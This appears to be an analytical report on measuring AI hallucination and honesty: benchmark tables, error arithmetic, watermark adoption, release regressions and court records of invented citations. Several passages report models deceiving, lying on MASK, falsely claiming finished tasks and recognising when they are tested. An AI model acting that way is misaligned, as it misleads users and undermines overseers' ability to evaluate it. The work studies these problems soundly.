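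| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 92% | 39% | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62% | 51% | 19% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 |

Some of these figures are calculated from published ones. Claude 4.1 Opus's accuracy is calculated from its net score and hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the hallucination rates for Sol and Astra at maximum reasoning effort and puts Astra's accuracy 4 points higher than Sol's. The table's accuracy levels for these two models assume that Astra's net score at that setting was 43, the same as at the next setting down. Only Fable 5.2 was tested on the newer, harder version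 of the test.

Multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other divides a change in wrong answers between the two causes. From Sol to Astra, the share of questions not answered correctly fell by 4 percentage points, and the two hallucination rates average 71.5%. Greater knowledge therefore accounts for 0.04 × 0.715, or about 3 points of the fall in wrong answers. The hallucination rate fell by 41 points, and the two models failed to answer an average of 40% of questions correctly, so less guessing accounts for 0.41 × 0.40, or about 16 points. The next table gives the results for four pairs of models, in percentage points.

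| Change of model | Effect of knowledge | Effect of guessing | Total change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | −3 | −16 | −19 |
| Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 | −1.2 | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to 5.2 | −8 | −4 | −12 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.2 | −23 | +4 | −19 |

OpenAI halved its model's wrong answers in one release, from Sol to Astra, mostly by getting the model to guess less. Accuracy also rose, so the drop did not come, on balance, from withholding answers that Sol would have got right. Anthropic's improvement from Fable 5.1 to 5.2 came mainly from greater knowledge. The two Fable versions were tested on different question sets, which makes the comparison less exact, but this probably understates the gain in knowledge because Fable 5.1's questions were easier.

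The last row is less encouraging. Fable 5.2 gives far fewer wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus, the best model of November 2025, because it knows far more. But when Fable 5.2 fails to answer correctly, it is more likely than the older model to give a wrong answer (57% against 48%). The two rates come from different sets of questions, and Fable 5.2's set is harder. Still, someone who asks about a subject that neither model has learned has little reason to expect a more cautious answer from the newer one.

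It also matters whether a model improved by knowing more or by guessing less, because developers control the two in different ways. Artificial Analysis finds that accuracy on this test rises strongly with size among open-weight models, which suggests that knowledge depends largely on expensive pretraining. Training experiments such as TruthRL changed how often a small model abstains by changing its rewards. Developers can therefore reduce guessing faster than they can add knowledge, but guessing can also return faster than gaps in knowledge.

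It did return in Fable 5.1. The model answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5, but it also guessed more, and the extra wrong answers kept its net score the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, compared with 87.8% for Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's own testing, Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, declined only about 2% of questions and did no better overall than Mythos 5.

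A customer who loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a correct one would have noticed the change. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable 5 would score about −0.6 and Fable 5.1 about −4.2. The unchanged net score is therefore a poor guide for a business that acts on answers without checking them.

### When use grows faster than accuracy

The total number of false answers depends on how many people use a model as well as on how often it is wrong:

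false answers = users × answers per user × error per answer

OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The later figure covers all OpenAI users, so it may include people who use only its other products. If the two figures are comparable, the number of users grew by about half. If use per person stayed the same, the share of answers that are false would have to fall by about a third to keep the total number of false answers from rising.

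| Fall in error per answer | Change in total false answers |
|---|---|
| None | +50% |
| 3% | +45% |
| 33% | None |
| 37% | −6% |
| 50% | −25% |

Two of these rows correspond to improvements that OpenAI has measured. GPT-5.5's responses contained an error 3% less often than GPT-5.4's, while GPT-5.5 Instant made about 37% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in conversations that users had flagged. If the first improvement were typical of ChatGPT as a whole over the period, users would have received many more false answers than before, whereas the second would imply slightly fewer.

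Neither figure describes ChatGPT's overall traffic from October to September, and the flagged conversations favour a new model. OpenAI could settle the question by running the same test, with the same grader, on a random sample of conversations every month and publishing the number of conversations each sample represents. Its published tests have changed too much between models to form a consistent series.

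The assumption that use per person stays constant is also doubtful. Someone who once asked a chatbot two questions a week may now have it draft contracts and summarise every meeting. If use per person grew by 20% as well, the number of answers would rise by 80%, and the error rate per answer would have to fall by about 44% to keep the total number of errors from rising.

A growing total of false answers doesn't necessarily mean that people are worse off. If a service goes from 100 million answers with a 10% error rate to 200 million with a 6% rate, false answers rise from 10 million to 12 million, but correct ones rise from 90 million to 188 million. Whether people are better off depends on how much harm the errors cause. The total counts a wrong film date and a wrong drug dose equally, so a regulator would want separate totals for subjects such as medicine and law.

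### How long adoption takes

Text watermarks give the clearest dates for measuring how long a company takes to adopt a known safeguard. Scott Aaronson proposed his method in 2022, and Google was watermarking Gemini's text by October 2024. Anthropic began watermarking text from new Claude models in August 2026, about 21 months after Google DeepMind published the method that Anthropic adapted. OpenAI had a working watermark years before it offered one to developers in the autumn of 2026.

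The length of the lag depends on the starting date. For Anthropic, October 2024 is a fairer start than 2011, because by then Google had published a detailed method for marking output and tested it on about 20 million real responses. Google Translate probably marked its output in 2011, and counting from that year, chatbot companies would have taken 13 to 15 years to adopt a known idea. But marking translated web pages doesn't establish that a method works on a modern chatbot without harming its answers.

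Anthropic adopted Google's method 21 months after its publication, a long delay compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after 84 days, so the delay was almost eight times as long as the interval between those releases. The law seems to have mattered more than further research, since Anthropic's commitment took effect on the same day as the European marking rules.

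Scoring rules changed much faster in one case. Kalai and colleagues released their argument for penalising wrong answers in September 2025, and AA-Omniscience appeared with such a penalty two months later. Artificial Analysis controls its own test and loses no customers when a model declines to answer, whereas OpenAI had evidence that a watermark could make people use ChatGPT less. This suggests that what the adopter stands to lose explains more of the delay than technical difficulty does, though two cases can't establish a general rule.

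Averaging the known delays between publication and adoption would understate the lag, because it leaves out safeguards that haven't been adopted yet. Suppose researchers published ten safeguards five years ago, and companies adopted three of them after two years. The average delay for those three is two years, but the other seven have already gone unused for five. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they solve it by reporting the share who have survived to each date. A similar measure for safeguards would give the share still unused after one year, two years and so on.

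Delaying a safeguard is also sometimes better. Obeso and colleagues judged their probes for made-up names and dates too unreliable for commercial use, because avoiding errors also meant losing about half of the correct answers. A company that adopted the probes immediately would have shortened its delay but made its product worse.

### How much output a safeguard covers

The share of output that a safeguard covers may not rise until long after a company adopts it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both adopted a watermark, but Anthropic marks text from its new models worldwide, while OpenAI plans to mark text by default only in the EU. A much larger share of Anthropic's output will therefore probably carry one.

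Nobody has published the share of all machine-written text that carries a mark. Calculating it would require each company to disclose how much text it produces, by country and product, and the total would still omit text from open-weight models.

Even a high figure would overstate how useful the mark is, because detectors miss marked text. The share of machine text that a detector would identify is

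coverage × detection rate

If half of machine-written passages carried a mark and a detector caught 80% of those, it would identify 40% of all machine-written passages. The share would fall to about 20% at the 39% detection rate that Nemecek and colleagues found for short prose marked with SynthID-Text. It would be under 9% at the 17% detection rate for OpenAI's mark after someone changes a quarter of the words. Most readers would identify none of these passages, since Anthropic and OpenAI currently limit who can use their detectors.

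Machine-written text published before marking began adds a further delay. If 60% of new machine-written pages carry a mark, but half of the machine-written pages on the web predate marking, then only 30% of all machine-written pages are marked. The 30% figure is the relevant one for filtering training data, and the 60% figure is the relevant one for checking this morning's news.

The same calculation applies to checking answers. Suppose a company runs a checker only on medical answers, which make up 5% of its traffic, and the checker catches 80% of the false claims in them. If false claims are equally common in all answers, the checker removes 4% of the total. If they are four times as common in medical answers as in others, those answers contain about 17% of all false claims, and the checker removes about 14%. A company that checks few answers can therefore remove a larger share of false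 claims by choosing the kinds of answers where they are most common.

It also matters which systems the tests cover. AA-Omniscience covers many models, but it tests each one without the prompts, documents or search tools that a company might add. A bank that builds a customer service assistant on one of those models has deployed a system that nobody outside the bank has tested.

### Releases that get worse

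Recent releases have not been consistently more truthful than the models they replaced, so customers have reason to check a new model before updating. GPT-5.2 deceived less often than GPT-5.1 in a trial on real conversations, but more often when an image was missing or a coding task was impossible. Mythos 5.1 lied more often than Mythos 5 on MASK, though it was less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

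The share of releases that count as regressions depends heavily on how a regression is defined. Among the three direct successions in the AA-Omniscience figures (Sol to Astra, Fable 5 to 5.1 and Fable 5.1 to 5.2), none lowered the net score, but one increased the share of wrong answers. Fable 5 to 5.1 also becomes a clear regression if MASK results are included. Customers should therefore define a regression by the errors that matter to them before looking at the results.

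Counting every decline on any test as a regression would produce too many false alarms. Suppose a new model is as truthful as the old one, and a developer compares them on 20 independent tests, each with a 5% probability of showing a decline by chance. The probability of at least one apparent decline is 1 − 0.95²⁰, about 64%. A sensible rule would count a decline only if it is larger than the sampling error and appears again in a second run.

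By that standard, the increase in wrong answers from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 looks real but small. It was 1.8 percentage points on 6,000 questions, with a sampling error of about 1.5 points, assuming the two sets of answers are independent. The decline in MASK scores from 91% to 85% is clearer.

A reliable count is hard to obtain because developers choose which results to publish. A company might leave out a test on which its new model did badly, and outside testers rarely run every honesty test on every version. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing Mythos 5.1's MASK score, but a simple tally would make Anthropic look worse than a competitor that published nothing. A fair count would use one fixed list of tests for all companies and record missing results as missing rather than as passes.

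### Harm that reaches the record

Unlike tests, which count errors, court records show some of the errors that got past every check. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court cases involving material that AI invented, most often citations of decisions that don't exist. It had recorded several hundred cases by late 2025.

A running total of cases can only rise, so the number of new cases per month is more informative. But the monthly number still depends on how many filings lawyers and litigants write with AI, how often the AI invents a citation, how often the person filing fails to notice, and how often someone records the case. The example below uses invented numbers to show how misleading the total can be.

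| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Share with an invented citation that nobody caught before filing | 2% | 1% |
| Filings affected | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of those that reach the database | 10% | 30% |
| Recorded cases | 200 | 600 |

Here the recorded cases triple, even though the number of affected filings hasn't changed and filings written with AI have become twice as reliable. Publicity could produce such an increase, because judges and opposing lawyers who have read about invented citations start looking for them. And if courts stopped mentioning these cases because they had become routine, the count could fall while the problem grew.

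The record is also late, because a judge may comment on an invented citation months after the lawyer filed it. The developer may have replaced the model by then, so the latest cases provide little evidence about current models.

An audit of a complete set of documents doesn't depend on anyone reporting errors. One such audit, of papers from three language-technology conferences, found that the share with made-up references rose about ninefold between 2024 and 2025. Better reporting can't explain that rise, although mistakes in extracting references could still distort the share measured in each year.

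Worse models are unlikely to explain the audit's result, because invented references became less common between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and web search reduced them further in later models. If a typical model invented half as many references in 2025 as in 2024, careless use must have grown about eighteenfold to produce that result. That multiple is only an illustration, but it makes growth in use the most plausible main cause. The same may be true of court filings, and someone could test this by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each year.

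Courts are also unusually good at finding this kind of error, because an opposing lawyer has a reason to look up each citation. When a chatbot gives a patient wrong advice at home, no opposing party is there to check it. So the lack of a comparable count for medicine is not evidence that the harm is smaller there.

Some tests now treat hallucinations as disqualifying. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, has 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas. Since version 1.1, a document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a court treats a brief than averaging would be, since an average lets good analysis make up for a false citation.

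### Whether evaluation is falling behind

All five measures depend on tests that can still distinguish better models from worse ones. The International AI Safety Report 2026 warns that testing before release has become harder, partly because models can more often recognise when they are being tested, and that good test results don't reliably predict how a system will behave in use. The 2026 AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford University, also describes safety evaluation as lagging behind capability, and finds that developers report capability results more consistently than results on responsible behaviour.

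In April 2025, OpenAI defended the balance between speed and thoroughness in its testing. That defence was about time, so it doesn't address the objection that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

The history of AA-Omniscience gives some support to both sides. Its questions were so hard in November 2025 that the best models scored barely above zero, yet by October 2026 Artificial Analysis had to drop many of them as too easy. Without changes, the test would have become much less useful within a year. Removing those questions kept it useful, although the new version has only half as many questions as the original.

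Graders can also become outdated, but an old grader can still compare short answers with reference answers well, because this is much easier than producing the answers. Until August 2026, Artificial Analysis used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to grade answers to Humanity's Last Exam, including those from far more capable models. When it switched to GPT-5.6 Luna for that test and two others, most models' scores on its overall index changed by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top.

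The same is unlikely to hold for long research reports or for deception, where no reference answer exists and the grader has to understand the work. In the DeepFact trial, annotators with doctoral-level training made more errors on reports outside their specialty. As models take on work that few people can check, evaluation of that work will probably fall behind first, even if tests of short factual answers keep up.
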